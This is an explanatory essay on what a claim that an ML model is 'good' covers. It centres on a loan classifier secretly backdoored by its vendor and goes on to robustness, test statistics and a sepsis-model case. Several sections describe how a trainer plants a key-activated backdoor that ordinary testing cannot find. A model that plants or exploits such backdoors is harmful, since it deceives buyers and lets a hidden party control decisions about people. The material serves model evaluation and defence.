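# What it means for a machine learning model to be good when it may hide an exploit

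## Background: a purchased model, a passed test and a possible exploit

A machine learning model is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Buyers mostly judge a model by testing it on cases whose right answers they already know, and they call it good if it gets nearly all of them right. But a model can pass this test and still contain an exploit, which is any way for someone to make it fail on purpose. In that case, it is not obvious what the buyer meant by "good", or whether the buyer had grounds for saying it.

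*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) describes a bank that hires an outside company, Snoogle, to build a program for deciding on loans. The program takes in a customer's name, age, income, address and requested loan amount, and approves or refuses the loan. Before relying on the program, the bank tests it on applications that it kept back from Snoogle and finds the decisions accurate. But Snoogle has built in a mechanism that lets it take any customer's application and work out a tiny change, say to the last few digits of the amount requested, that makes the program approve the loan. Snoogle can sell this on the side as a "profile-cleaning" service, while the bank's test results look normal.

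Snoogle is fictional, but firms do buy models from outsiders. Training takes expertise and a great deal of computing power, and Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors*, an article on the same research, gives each as a reason to outsource it. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of financial firms, third-party implementations made up a third of all uses of AI, up from 17% two years earlier. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, said in 2025 that credit unions increasingly rely on outside technology providers for AI-driven services. Neither of these last two sources is specifically about lending decisions, so they show only that the bank's position is common.

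### Training and testing a classifier

The bank's program is a classifier, a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. Here the input is one completed application and the categories are "approve" and "refuse".

To build the classifier, Snoogle needs training data: past applications, each with a label that records how the loan turned out. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues, 2026) uses real data of this kind, nearly 400,000 loans from the American company Lending Club. Each loan is labelled either "fully paid" or "charged off", which means that the lender gave up on getting the money back. A classifier contains a large number of adjustable numbers, called weights, that together determine its output. The training procedure repeatedly runs the past applications through the classifier, compares each output with the label,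 and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the mistakes. Nobody writes down the resulting rule, and in a large network nobody can simply read it from the weights either.

Success on the training data proves little. A program that only stored every past loan with its outcome would make no mistakes on those loans but would be useless for the next customer. So the people who build or buy a classifier keep some labelled cases out of training and use them afterwards as test data. Niewzwaag and colleagues train on 80% of their loans and test on the other 20%. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* calls this split the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on: builders may do as they like with the training set, and the test set is for ranking the results.

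The error rate is the share of cases that the classifier gets wrong. If the bank tests the classifier on 1,000 held-out applications and 50 of the decisions are wrong, the error rate on that test is 5%. This figure counts refusing someone who would have repaid the same as approving someone who will not repay, although the two mistakes cost the bank very different amounts.

The loans to those 1,000 people are over, so the bank's practical interest is in future customers. The population of a claim about a model is the set of people, cases or inputs that the claim covers. For the bank, this might be everyone who will apply at its branches next year. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) distinguishes the average error on the test items, which the bank can calculate, from the expected error, which is the average error the model would make over the whole population. Nobody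 can observe the expected error directly, so the bank uses the test score as an estimate. The estimate is good only if the test is large enough and the bank chose the cases suitably.

The expected error is an average over a probability distribution of applications, so each kind of application counts in proportion to how often it arrives. Snoogle's scheme depends on the fact that applications of a kind that almost never arrives add almost nothing to the expected error, even if the classifier gets all of them wrong.

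### An ordinary error, an adversarial example and a backdoor

Suppose a woman who runs a seasonal business applies for a loan. Her income looks erratic on the form, few past borrowers in the training data resemble her, and the classifier rejects her application although she would have repaid the loan. This is an ordinary error that nobody planned and nobody benefits from. If the test data contain enough people like her, such mistakes show up in the error rate, and the bank can decide whether to accept them.

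Suppose a man who is in no position to repay applies for a loan online and gives its purpose as "small business". The classifier refuses him. He tries the form again with other answers and finds that "debt consolidation" gets him approved. His second application is an adversarial example, an input designed to make a model fail. The weakness he found is a by-product of training that nobody planted, and anyone else who looks for it may find it too. Stated purpose is one of the details that Niewzwaag and colleagues judged an applicant could realistically manipulate. The others were postal code, income, the ratio of debt to income, and two measures of revolving credit, such as card balances.

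Many researchers add that an adversarial example must differ only slightly from an honest input. This requirement comes from work on images, where it means a change too faint for a person to see, and it is harder to apply to a form. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, ask whether changing a transaction from $200 to $201, or an Android phone to an iPhone, is imperceptible, and conclude that the notion is ill-defined for such data. They propose measuring a change by what it costs the person who makes it. For a set of loan applications, they assume that using a different email address, or applying on another weekday or at another hour, costs ten cents. A new SIM card costs $10, signing a car over to someone else for the duration of the application $100, and a forged diploma $1,000. The amounts are rough assumptions,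 but the ordering seems right, and a lender could worry about how cheaply an applicant can make such changes.

A change that turns a refusal into an approval is not always an attack. If someone pays off a credit card before applying for a loan, gets the loan and repays it, they have changed both the classifier's input and its output, but the classifier has not failed.

A backdoor is an exploit planted in a model by whoever made or altered it. Suppose the man who cannot repay gives up on the online form and pays Snoogle, which tells him to ask for 15,037 instead of 15,000. The classifier then approves him. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a backdoor as a pair of procedures. The first replaces honest training and produces a classifier, which Snoogle delivers, and a backdoor key, which Snoogle keeps. The key is the secret information that lets its holder use the backdoor. The second procedure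 takes the key and any application, and returns a very similar application for which the classifier's output is reversed. The key holder could therefore also turn an approval into a refusal, given a chance to tamper with the form. The holder can also help other people use the backdoor. Yuval Ishai, a cryptographer interviewed by Quanta Magazine, imagines telling friends how they "should slightly perturb your data to get favorable treatment".

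The man's altered request for 15,037 is also an adversarial example, since someone designed it to make the classifier fail. An adversarial example is an input, while a backdoor is something in the model that lets whoever holds the key produce such inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that anyone may be able to exploit an accidental weakness, but finding the inputs that trigger the backdoors they describe requires a key that only the malicious trainer and the trainer's friends have.

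A planted exploit can be easier to detect. *Backdoors in ML Models* (Vaikuntanathan, Choi and Wu, 2026), lecture notes from a course at MIT, mentions a cruder kind of tampering, in which the trainer makes the model misclassify everyone from a particular zip code. A bank that broke down its test results by zip code would have a fair chance of noticing. The notes then retell the loan story with a startup in Snoogle's place, and in that version the bank has no such chance because the activating inputs are too rare. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, includes rarity in its definition. The signal that sets off a planted fault has to be uncommon in normal use, or the fault would harm the model's ordinary performance and make users suspicious.

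A classifier might withstand either the man at his keyboard or the company with the key and still fail against the other. Security researchers therefore begin with a threat model, a statement of what an adversary wants, knows and can do. The MIT notes define theirs by the adversary's goal and capabilities; Vassilev and colleagues add knowledge as a separate heading. The man wants one loan, knows only the answers he gets back, and can change only his own form. Snoogle wants to sell hundreds of approvals. It knows the whole classifier and the key, but it needs each customer to type in the digits.

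### Two verdicts on the same model

Suppose a former Snoogle employee tells the bank everything, and a lending manager and a security officer review the evidence together. They agree that the classifier misjudges 5% of the applicants who fill in the form unaided. They also agree that it has a backdoor, which lets the holder of the key get any application approved by changing a few digits, and that an applicant without the key would almost never find the right digits by chance. The manager says the model is good because it is right about nearly all applicants and the bank has never had a better one. The security officer says it is bad because an outside company can control its decisions.

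Both of them could correctly predict what the classifier would do with any application, altered or not, so more testing would teach them nothing. They may disagree about Snoogle, for instance about how many customers it would find and how soon somebody would talk, but they could settle those questions about people and money and still use the word "good" differently.

The manager and the security officer disagree partly about wording. If the manager says the model is "accurate for applicants who act without Snoogle's help" and the security officer says it is "open to control by whoever holds the key", both are right. Anyone who calls a model good should therefore name the purpose, the population, the conditions of use and the adversary for which the claim holds. The wording matters in practice because a board that hears "the model is good" will put the model to work, probably without asking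 which of the two claims its staff had in mind.

Even the manager's longer sentence is ambiguous, because it refers to "nearly all applicants" and Snoogle can change who belongs to that group. Suppose 1,000 people apply next year and, without Snoogle's influence, the classifier would be wrong about 50 of them. If 100 of the applicants it would have correctly refused buy the profile-cleaning service, it will be wrong about 150. The error rate triples even though the model's weights haven't changed. Whether the manager is right therefore depends on which applicants the claim covers and whose influence they are acting under.

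Even if the bank and Snoogle agreed completely on what "good" means, the bank would have no way to check part of it by testing the classifier. In real life no employee comes forward, and the bank has only the classifier and its own test data. It can use those data to estimate how often the classifier errs when customers apply unaided, but they provide almost no evidence about whether a backdoor exists, because they include hardly any of the applications that would reveal it. The bank could try small alterations of its own, but Goldwasser and colleagues show that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a trainer can hide a backdoor from any practical test. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, reach a related result for a large class of deep networks, and see in it a basic imbalance of power between those who train models and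 those who use them.

It is also not obvious who should write down the conditions. Goldwasser and colleagues imagine clients who contract for a high-quality model "trained to their specification", which would leave the job to the bank. But if the bank specifies only a maximum error rate, Snoogle can meet the specification with a classifier that contains a backdoor. Snoogle knows how it trained the classifier but may not know who the bank's customers are, while the bank knows its customers but may know nothing about attacks. An independent tester might know enough about both, if someone paid for the work. Whoever claims that the model has an exploit could also be expected to state the conditions, because "this model has an exploit" is about as incomplete as "this model is good" without saying who could use the exploit, what that person would need to know, and which entries on the form they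 would have to change.

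## Good for what, for whom and in which circumstances

"This model is good" is an incomplete claim because of how the word "good" works. Peter Geach's *Good and Evil* (1956) separates adjectives that describe a thing by themselves from adjectives that need a noun. "Red" is the first kind. "That is a red car" splits into "that is red" and "that is a car", and two people could supply one half each. Geach imagines seeing the colour of a distant object while a keener-sighted but colour-blind friend sees that it is a car. "Big" is the second kind, since a big flea is not a big animal. Geach argued that "good" behaves like "big" and that "there is only being a good or bad so-and-so". He reasoned that nobody could discover that something is a good car by learning separately that it is good and that it is a car.

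What counts as good depends on the kind of thing being judged, but that does not make it a matter of taste. Geach compares "good" to "the square of". You can't square every number by multiplying it by the same number, yet each number has exactly one square. Likewise, once someone supplies the noun, whether a thing is a good one can be a plain fact, and a speaker can state that fact without approving of the thing, as when Geach calls a man a good burglar. Other philosophers reply that some uses of the word need no noun, since one can think a nuclear missile is a bad thing while admitting that it is an excellent missile. That dispute matters for ethics, but Geach's account seems right for a product that a bank is thinking of buying.

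Some nouns set a standard for "good" because they tell us what a thing is for. A hygrometer measures humidity, and Geach says that a person who does not know what hygrometers are for does not really know what the word means. Other nouns, such as his examples "thing" and "event", set no such standard. Caesar's murder was a bad thing to happen to a living organism and a good fate for a man who wanted people to worship him, but Geach thinks it senseless to ask whether it was a good event. "Machine learning model" is closer to "event" than to "hygrometer", because it describes how a program was made, by learning from examples, and covers programs that refuse loans, forecast rain and translate letters. People expect any such program to beat guesswork on new cases, but that is a very low standard.

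"Loan classifier" is a better noun, but it doesn't settle the disagreement at the bank. The lending manager was judging how well the classifier predicts repayment among people who apply unaided, and Snoogle's classifier does that well. The security officer was judging how well it protects the bank's money from people trying to get past it, which it does badly. The classifier is also very good for Snoogle, which makes money by selling the approvals.

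### Adequacy for a purpose

Philosophers of science face the same problem when they ask what makes a scientific model good. In the handbook chapter *Model Evaluation*, Wendy Parker (2024) lists several possible meanings of quality: accurate and comprehensive representation of the world, similarity to it in the relevant respects, or fitness for a purpose. She has long argued for the last of these. On her adequacy-for-purpose view, evaluating a model means finding out whether someone can use it to do a particular job. This view suits machine learning because, as Freiesleben and Grote (2023) observe in *Beyond generalization*, capturing the structure of the world matters there only so far as it improves a model's predictions.

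Parker defines a model as adequate for a purpose in an instance of use if and only if using it on that occasion achieves the purpose. She defines it as adequate for a purpose in a type of use if and only if uses of that type are very likely to achieve the purpose. A description of a type of use must include who uses the model, how, and in what range of circumstances. Her example is a computer model that predicts whether a hurricane will raise the sea above dangerous levels. The users are forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center, who follow a set procedure, and the circumstances include a climate like today's and no power cuts.

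Suppose the bank's purpose is to lend to people who will repay and to refuse those who won't. If the classifier approves a florist and she repays, it was adequate in that instance. A coin toss that led the bank to approve her would have been adequate too. When the bank refuses someone, it can never judge whether the classifier was adequate, because it doesn't find out whether that person would have repaid.

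Even for a single instance, the verdict depends on the exact purpose. Bokulich and Parker (2021), in *Data models, representation and adequacy-for-purpose*, extend this view from models to data. In their example, a meteorologist adds up a year of rain-gauge readings and gets a total within 8% of the truth. The readings were adequate if she needed an estimate accurate to within 10%, but not if she needed one within 5%.

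The bank will use the classifier on thousands of people, so it mainly wants adequacy in a type of use. The definition uses "very likely" without giving a number, so the bank has to choose one.

Both definitions imply that an adequate model must suit not only its target, the part of the world it represents, but also its user, the way it is used, the background circumstances and the purpose, all jointly. A mismatch with any of these could make Snoogle's classifier inadequate even if its weights stayed the same.

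The classifier is meant to predict whether the bank's own applicants will repay their loans. If Snoogle trained it on loans to salaried Americans and the bank lends to fishermen, the relationship it learned between income and repayment may not hold.

The user is whoever acts on the output. If the classifier also reports a score, and a loan officer takes a high score to mean a safe borrower when it means a risky one, the bank will lend to the wrong people even though the model is accurate. *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (Ratti and Zuchowski, 2026) mentions a related problem: when the instructions for a system are unclear, people may not be able to tell whether the operator or the system caused an error.

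The rules around the classifier are part of how it is used. The man who changed "small business" to "debt consolidation" succeeded because the bank's website let him try again. If the bank accepted only one application per person per month, the same classifier would be harder for him to fool.

Background circumstances include interest rates, unemployment and what other lenders offer. It is less clear whether they include a company that holds a secret key, and the answer affects whether one blames the model or its circumstances.

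If a model's purpose is "deciding on loans", that could mean predicting repayment, making a profit or treating applicants fairly. Parker notes that evaluators often have to clear up such ambiguities before they can start. The purpose might also include explaining refusals to customers. A classifier whose weights nobody can interpret could be useless for this even if it decides adequately.

The word "jointly" matters because a fault in one place can be harmless given what happens in another. Suppose the classifier is too generous to the self-employed. This may cost almost nothing at a bank where staff check every self-employed applicant's accounts by hand, but it could ruin a bank that pays out automatically. An evaluator who looked only at the classifier could not tell how much damage the fault would do.

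### Robustness needs a domain

The security officer would probably say that the bank needs a robust classifier. Freiesleben and Grote noticed that researchers use "robust" in many narrow senses or leave it vague, and they propose a general definition with four parts. The target is whatever should stay stable (this is a different use of the word from Parker's). The modifier is whatever might change. The domain is the set of changes to the modifier that the claim covers. The tolerance is the largest movement in the target that one is willing to accept. The target is robust to the modifier if no change within the domain moves the target by more than the tolerance. In symbols, with $T$ for the target, $M$ for the modifier, $D_M$ for the domain and $\alpha_T$ for the tolerance:

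$$\text{for all } m \in D_M:\quad d_T\big(T,\; T_{\mathrm{do}(M)=m}\big) \le \alpha_T$$

Here $d_T$ measures the distance between two values of the target. $\mathrm{do}(M)=m$ means that somebody sets the modifier to $m$, rather than just observing cases where it happens to have that value.

Suppose the target is the classifier's error rate, which is 5% when people apply unaided, and the modifier is how applicants fill in the form. The bank tolerates a change of two percentage points. If everybody applies on a different weekday, the error rate becomes 5.2%, and if everybody changes the requested amount by a few random dollars, it becomes 5.1%. The classifier is robust if the domain contains only those two changes. It is no longer robust if the domain also includes the change in which 100 applicants use the profile-cleaning service, because the error rate then triples to 15%.

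Calling a classifier robust without specifying a domain is therefore almost uninformative. Every classifier is robust on some domain, because one can choose a domain that contains no changes. Practically no classifier is robust on every domain. Even one that is usually right but makes some mistakes would have a 100% error rate if, from tomorrow, the only people who applied were those it misjudges. Freiesleben and Grote cite more general theorems to the same effect and conclude that universal domains generally make little sense.

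The person making the claim also has to set the tolerance. Freiesleben and Grote would demand much more stability from a model that supports clinical decisions than from one that detects emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

Under Freiesleben and Grote's definition of robustness, every change in the domain counts equally, however improbable. A single rare change is therefore enough to defeat a claim of robustness if the domain includes it, even though rare cases hardly affect the expected error.

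Freiesleben and Grote's definition is limited for a buyer because it covers how much a model's performance changes, not how good that performance is. A program that approves loans by tossing a coin has an error rate of about 50% on any day and with any form, so it counts as robust. Freiesleben and Grote themselves acknowledge that a model that does badly under the conditions it was trained for has bigger problems than robustness. The bank needs a limit on the error rate itself.

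### A blank specification

Parker's account covers purpose, users and circumstances but has no numbers in it. Freiesleben and Grote's has a domain and a tolerance but no minimum level of performance. Together they supply most of what a complete claim of quality needs, and one can write it as a sentence with gaps:

*For [purpose], on [population], under [conditions of use] and against [adversary], the model's [measure] meets [threshold], and the evidence supports this with [confidence].*

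| Gap | What goes in it | A question the bank would have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The job, and what counts as doing it | Was an approval correct if the borrower repaid late? |
| Population | The people, cases or inputs covered, and how often each kind occurs | Does it include people who apply through brokers? |
| Conditions of use | Equipment, procedure, operator, settings, time | May staff overrule the classifier? |
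| Adversary | What someone who wants the model to fail knows and can do, or "none" | Which entries can an applicant falsify, and at what cost? |
| Measure | The quantity that sums up performance | Does a bad loan count for more than a lost customer? |
| Threshold | The value that the measure has to reach | Is 5% low enough? |
| Confidence | How strong the evidence is | How often would a worse model pass the same test by luck? |

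The gaps from purpose to threshold define the claim. Confidence depends on the evidence for that claim, which may be weak even if the claim is true.

If the measure is an error rate, the claim has a compact form. Write $R(f; P, C, a)$ for the error of model $f$ on population $P$ under conditions $C$ when an adversary takes action $a$, let $A$ be the set of actions open to that adversary, and let $\tau$ be the threshold. Then the claim is

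$$\max_{a \in A} R(f; P, C, a) \le \tau$$

If the adversary is "none", $A$ contains only the action of doing nothing, and the claim is an ordinary one about expected error. The lending manager's claim is of this kind, and it is complete. A claim that leaves the adversary blank is incomplete, because readers can fill in whatever reassures them. The purpose has no symbol, but it is the reason for choosing a particular measure and threshold.

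The adversary should be specified separately from the circumstances and the domain because it reacts to the model. An adversary can look for the people whom the model classifies badly, while a recession would affect them only by chance.

The threshold can be relative to what an institution already does. In *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, De Unánue and Sobrino (2026) write about models in government and public policy. They hold that a model is good if its use has the effects the institution wants, compared with the institution's current practice. They cite a system for reducing the number of people in jail before trial, which its evaluators compared with the rule court services were already using rather than with an ideal. This is sensible, and it is close to the manager's remark that the bank has never had a better classifier. But the comparison has to include the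 adversary. The loan officers whom the classifier replaced may have made more honest mistakes, and a crook could have bribed one of them, but nobody had a key that worked on all of them at once.

### Rankings that name no purpose

People rank models without naming a purpose. Engineers say that this year's model is better than last year's, leaderboards put models in order, and everybody seems to understand what they mean. This looks like evidence that a model can be good without being good for a particular purpose.

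When people call something good, they usually have a purpose in mind that they don't state. Geach allowed for this when he said that "thing", in "a good thing", can stand in for a more specific noun that the context supplies. A ranking by accuracy also assumes a purpose, being right as often as possible with all mistakes counting the same, but readers of the ranking may have a different one.

Suppose that out of 1,000 loan applications, classifier A wrongly refuses 20 and wrongly approves 30, while classifier B wrongly refuses 50 and wrongly approves 10. A makes 50 mistakes and B makes 60, so A is more accurate. But if a wrongful refusal costs the bank $500 in lost interest and a wrongful approval costs $10,000, A's mistakes cost $310,000 and B's cost $125,000. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) concludes that no single metric can indicate quality for every problem. Similarly,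 *Eval Factsheets* (2025), a proposed standard form for documenting AI evaluations, says that a method of measurement may be right for one purpose and inadequate for another.

The objection is more persuasive when one model beats another on every measure people care about. Then people can agree on which model is better without agreeing on what it is for. Bokulich and Parker similarly accept that data with high accuracy and fine resolution serve a broad range of purposes, although a researcher in a hurry may do better with coarser data that are faster to process. Still, a model that is better for all the usual purposes is better relative to those purposes, and it may not be good for any of them. The best of three loan classifiers can be too poor to use, and it can contain a backdoor if none of the measures involved an adversary.

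### Narrow circumstances

If a model's quality depends on the circumstances, it seems a seller could easily make a poor model sound good. Snoogle could find a small group that its poor classifier happens to judge well, such as salaried homeowners who apply on Tuesdays, and truthfully call the classifier good for that group.

Once the specification is filled in, however, the bank can see that most of its customers are not salaried homeowners who apply on Tuesdays. Medicine already works this way. Ratti and Zuchowski draw on an account of drug development by the bioethicists Alex London and Jonathan Kimmelman, in which a chemical is not a treatment by itself. Researchers must also find the dose, the timing and the kind of patient for which it works, and the limits beyond which it stops working. Selling a drug that helps with only one rare disease isn't fraud as long as the label names the disease.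 Geach's point about nouns also limits what a seller can truthfully claim. Offering "a good loan classifier" without qualification implies that it can handle the usual range of applicants, so Snoogle would be saying something false if it made that offer.

The trick is harder to spot if the seller picks the group after seeing the test results. Suppose a classifier errs 5% of the time on every kind of applicant, and the seller splits 1,000 test applications into 20 groups of 50. The chance of no mistakes in a particular group is $0.95^{50}$, or about 7.7%, so the chance that at least one group comes out perfect is about 80%. Snoogle could then advertise flawless results for that group, although the classifier is no better for it than for any other. The remedy is to name the population before the test, or to retest the classifier on new applications from the chosen group.

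With either remedy, Snoogle can still write "none" under "adversary" and make a true claim. The bank has to notice the word and understand that the claim gives no assurance against anyone trying to cheat.

### Makers who never meet the users

Jacqueline Mae Wallis argues in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling* (2026) that when one group of people generates data and another uses them, the separation can prevent adequacy for purpose from being a good tool for evaluation. Wallis uses an example from microbiome bioinformatics, the computer analysis of communities of microbes, to challenge Bokulich and Parker's view of data models, which are processed versions of data such as corrected measurements or graphs. The argument does not concern machine learning models, and Wallis says only that separation can have this effect.

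The worry also applies to Snoogle, which may not know whom a bank lends to, and to the bank, which did not see the training. If neither can apply the standard, the standard may not be useful.

Part of the answer is that a standard can be correct even when nobody is well placed to apply it. That would be little help to the bank, but another of Bokulich and Parker's standards may help more. Besides adequacy in an instance, they define adequacy given resources, which data meet if the user has access to enough information, equipment and skill to achieve the purpose with them in some coherent way. The meteorologist's rain gauge loses some rain to the wind, so her total is not accurate to within 5%. If she also has wind records and a reliable equation for the loss, she can correct the readings and reach 5%. Somebody else might use the same readings to estimate the wind, which the people who set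 up the gauge regarded as a nuisance. The collectors did not have to foresee either use, but they did have to record what they measured and how.

Ratti and Zuchowski propose records of this kind for machine learning. They distinguish a system's reliability in the setting where its makers built it from its reliability elsewhere, and they want makers to document the "boundaries of reliability": who can operate the system, what hardware and software it needs, and where the training data came from. A later user compares these with their own situation, as a doctor checks whether a patient resembles the patients in a trial. With such a record, Snoogle can describe the conditions, and each bank can judge whether its own are similar enough.

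De Unánue and Sobrino would doubt that this is enough, since they hold that a model depends on one organisation at one moment and cannot be transferred. Taken strictly, this would mean that a buyer could never learn anything from a seller's tests, which is hard to believe if the two are similar banks in the same town. Their reasons better support testing the model again after the purchase, because a model in use changes people's decisions, and those decisions change the cases it receives next.

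Good records largely answer Wallis on ordinary mismatches between a model and its new surroundings. They help much less against an exploit that the maker has planted, because the bank would be relying on Snoogle to describe the limits of its own product. Snoogle could truthfully fill in every line about users, hardware and data and still leave out the key.

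## What a test score establishes, and for which population

The bank does not have to rely on Snoogle's records for everything, because it can test the classifier itself. Statisticians call the score on $n$ test loans the empirical error:

$$\hat R(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is an application, $y_i$ is the right decision on it, and $\ell$ is 1 if the classifier $f$ gets the decision wrong and 0 otherwise. The expected error $R(f) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X), Y)]$ is the same average taken over the whole population.

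Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions under which the empirical error is a sound estimate of the expected error. The test set must be independent of the model, consist of independent draws from a single distribution (the population in question), and be large enough.

The bank meets the condition about the model the first time it runs the test, because Snoogle has never seen the loans. But suppose the classifier fails, the bank reports the score, Snoogle sends a new version, and they repeat this until a version passes. Snoogle still hasn't seen the test loans, but it has learned from the scores which changes happened to suit them. Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, warn that anyone who uses the same data to choose a model and to grade it will tend to overestimate its performance, so strictly speaking, one can use a test set only once.

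People often break this rule, and the damage is sometimes smaller than one would fear. For years, computer vision researchers tuned their models against the same ImageNet photographs. Freiesleben and Zezulka recount how Recht and colleagues collected a new set in 2019, copying the original method as closely as they could. Models did about 11 to 14% worse on the new photographs, but their ranking stayed the same. The drop was smaller for newer and more accurate models, which would be odd if they owed their success to tuning against the old photographs. Recht and colleagues therefore attributed the drop to subtle differences between the two sets. It probably came from a change of population rather than a breach of the first condition.

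Nobody can directly test whether data are independent draws from one population, and a bank has good reasons to doubt that its loan data are. It knows the outcomes only of loans it granted, so its test data represent people its loan officers approved in the past. Next year's applicants will include many people those officers would have turned away. Defaults can also share a cause. If a factory closes and fifty of its workers default, it would be a mistake to count this as fifty separate pieces of evidence, because the bank has learned about only one factory.

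### Ten thousand test loans

Suppose all three conditions hold. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how far the score is likely to stray from the expected error:

$$\Pr\big(|\hat R(f) - R(f)| \ge t\big) \le 2e^{-2nt^2}$$

Setting the right-hand side to 5% and $n$ to 10,000 gives $t \approx 0.0136$, or about 1.4 percentage points. If the classifier misclassifies 500 of the 10,000 loans, the bank can say with 95% confidence that the classifier's expected error lies between 3.6% and 6.4%. The calculation does not depend on the size of the population, the length of the form or the complexity of the classifier, so a buyer can learn how often a model errs without understanding how it works.

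The margin shrinks only with the square root of the number of loans. A test with 1,000 loans has a margin of 4.3 points either way, and reducing it to 0.1 points would take about 1.8 million loans. Hoeffding's inequality gives a cautious margin because it holds for any error rate. For a rate near 5%, the usual approximation gives a margin of about 0.4 points with 10,000 loans.

The 95% refers to the procedure. As Grote and colleagues point out, the guarantee holds before anyone draws the sample. Once the bank has its 10,000 loans, they may happen to be unrepresentative, and the bank couldn't tell from the score.

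The margin of 1.4 points may not hold if its conditions are broken. If the bank tries 20 classifiers on the same loans and keeps the best, it needs a margin of 1.8 points to cover all 20 at once. That increase is small, but it assumes that Snoogle fixed all 20 before the first test. If each version depends on the score of the one before, this simple correction no longer applies. Dependence between loans can widen the margin much more. In an extreme case where the loans come in clusters of 50 that all turn out alike, 10,000 loans carry only as much information as 200 independent ones, and the margin for a single classifier is 9.6 points.

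Now suppose the classifier makes no mistakes on the 10,000 loans. If its true error rate were $p$, the chance of this result would be $(1-p)^{10{,}000}$, which falls below 5% once $p$ exceeds about 0.03%. So the bank can be 95% confident that the classifier errs on no more than 3 applicants in 10,000. That still allows 300 mistakes among a million applicants, and the test doesn't identify which applicants would be misclassified.

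### From a score to a wider claim

The bank's board wants assurance that the classifier will make few mistakes next year, which the arithmetic alone can't establish. Freiesleben and Zezulka borrow a procedure from psychological testing, where examiners similarly have to justify drawing conclusions about a person's mind from a questionnaire score. The evaluator states the intended conclusion exactly, lists the assumptions that would make it follow from the score, gathers evidence for and against each assumption, and then narrows the conclusion to what the evidence supports.

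The bank might conclude that the classifier will err on about 5% of the people who apply next year. This requires the three conditions above and also that next year's applicants resemble the borrowers in the test. The bank could look for evidence of this by comparing incomes and ages in the two groups, or by checking whether the error rate differed between older and newer loans. If the test data include nobody whom a loan officer had refused, the bank should narrow the claim to the kind of applicants it used to approve.

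Reported error rates on ImageNet fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. Freiesleben and Zezulka deny that this means computers now misread fewer than 4% of photographs in general, since the rates rise sharply on even slightly different pictures. They do accept that a model which beats another on ImageNet will tend to beat it on other image tasks. That is enough for an engineer choosing between methods, but it is of little use to a bank deciding whether a 5% error rate is low enough, because the bank needs to know the actual rate.

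An accurate score can still measure the wrong thing. Freiesleben and Zezulka also discuss WeatherBench, a standard test for weather forecasting on which GraphCast, a machine learning model, beat the established physical forecast on several measures. GraphCast's forecasts for later days tend to be blurry, because a vague forecast is rarely far wrong. The usual measures penalise this blurriness too little during storms, because storms are rare and have little effect on an average.

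### Inputs that a test will never contain

Inputs that activate a well-made backdoor are very rare. In the simplest construction that Goldwasser and colleagues describe, the trainer chooses a secret string of $n$ bits at random. The network computes $n$ bits from each input and activates the backdoor only if all of them match the secret. For any given input, the chance of a match is $2^{-n}$.

Take $n = 128$. The chance that even one of the bank's 10,000 test applications matches is at most

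$$10{,}000 \times 2^{-128} \approx 3 \times 10^{-35}$$

The bank would need to test about $2.4 \times 10^{38}$ applications to have an even chance of finding one that triggers the exploit. At a billion applications a second, this would take more than 500 billion times the age of the universe.

Choosing the test applications more cleverly does not help. The probability that an application triggers the backdoor comes from the random choice of the secret, so it is the same for applications from florists, from fishermen, or invented by the bank, as long as whoever picks them doesn't know the secret or how the network checks for it. Triggers are deliberately rare, because common ones would reveal the backdoor.

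The backdoor therefore adds at most $3 \times 10^{-39}$ to the expected error among people who apply unaided. But the probability behind this bound, $2^{-128}$, applies only to that population. If one applicant in ten bought Snoogle's profile-cleaning service, a random test of 10,000 applications would contain about 1,000 altered ones, and the bank would see the damage at once. The bank has no such sample because its test data predate the service.

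### A sepsis model in other hospitals

A population can change without an adversary causing it. A well-known example in medicine is a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Epic Systems, whose software stores patient records for a large share of American hospitals, released the model in 2018. It calculates every patient's risk every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

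*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) evaluated Epic's sepsis prediction model on 27,697 adults who had 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. It measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. The model's AUC at Michigan was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

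Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, and at the alert threshold the researchers examined, the model missed 1,709 of them, or 67%. It still raised alerts in 6,971 stays, about 18% of the total. At most 843 of those alerts were for patients with sepsis, so doctors would have had to examine about eight patients to find one case.

With so many patients, the 95% confidence interval around 0.63 ran only from 0.62 to 0.64. Chance therefore cannot explain the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's, and a larger test by Epic on the same kind of data would not have closed it. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes much of the gap to how each side defined sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and excluded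 scores from after a clinician had acted. Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Karandeep Singh, who co-wrote the study, did not think Epic's analysis was wrong.

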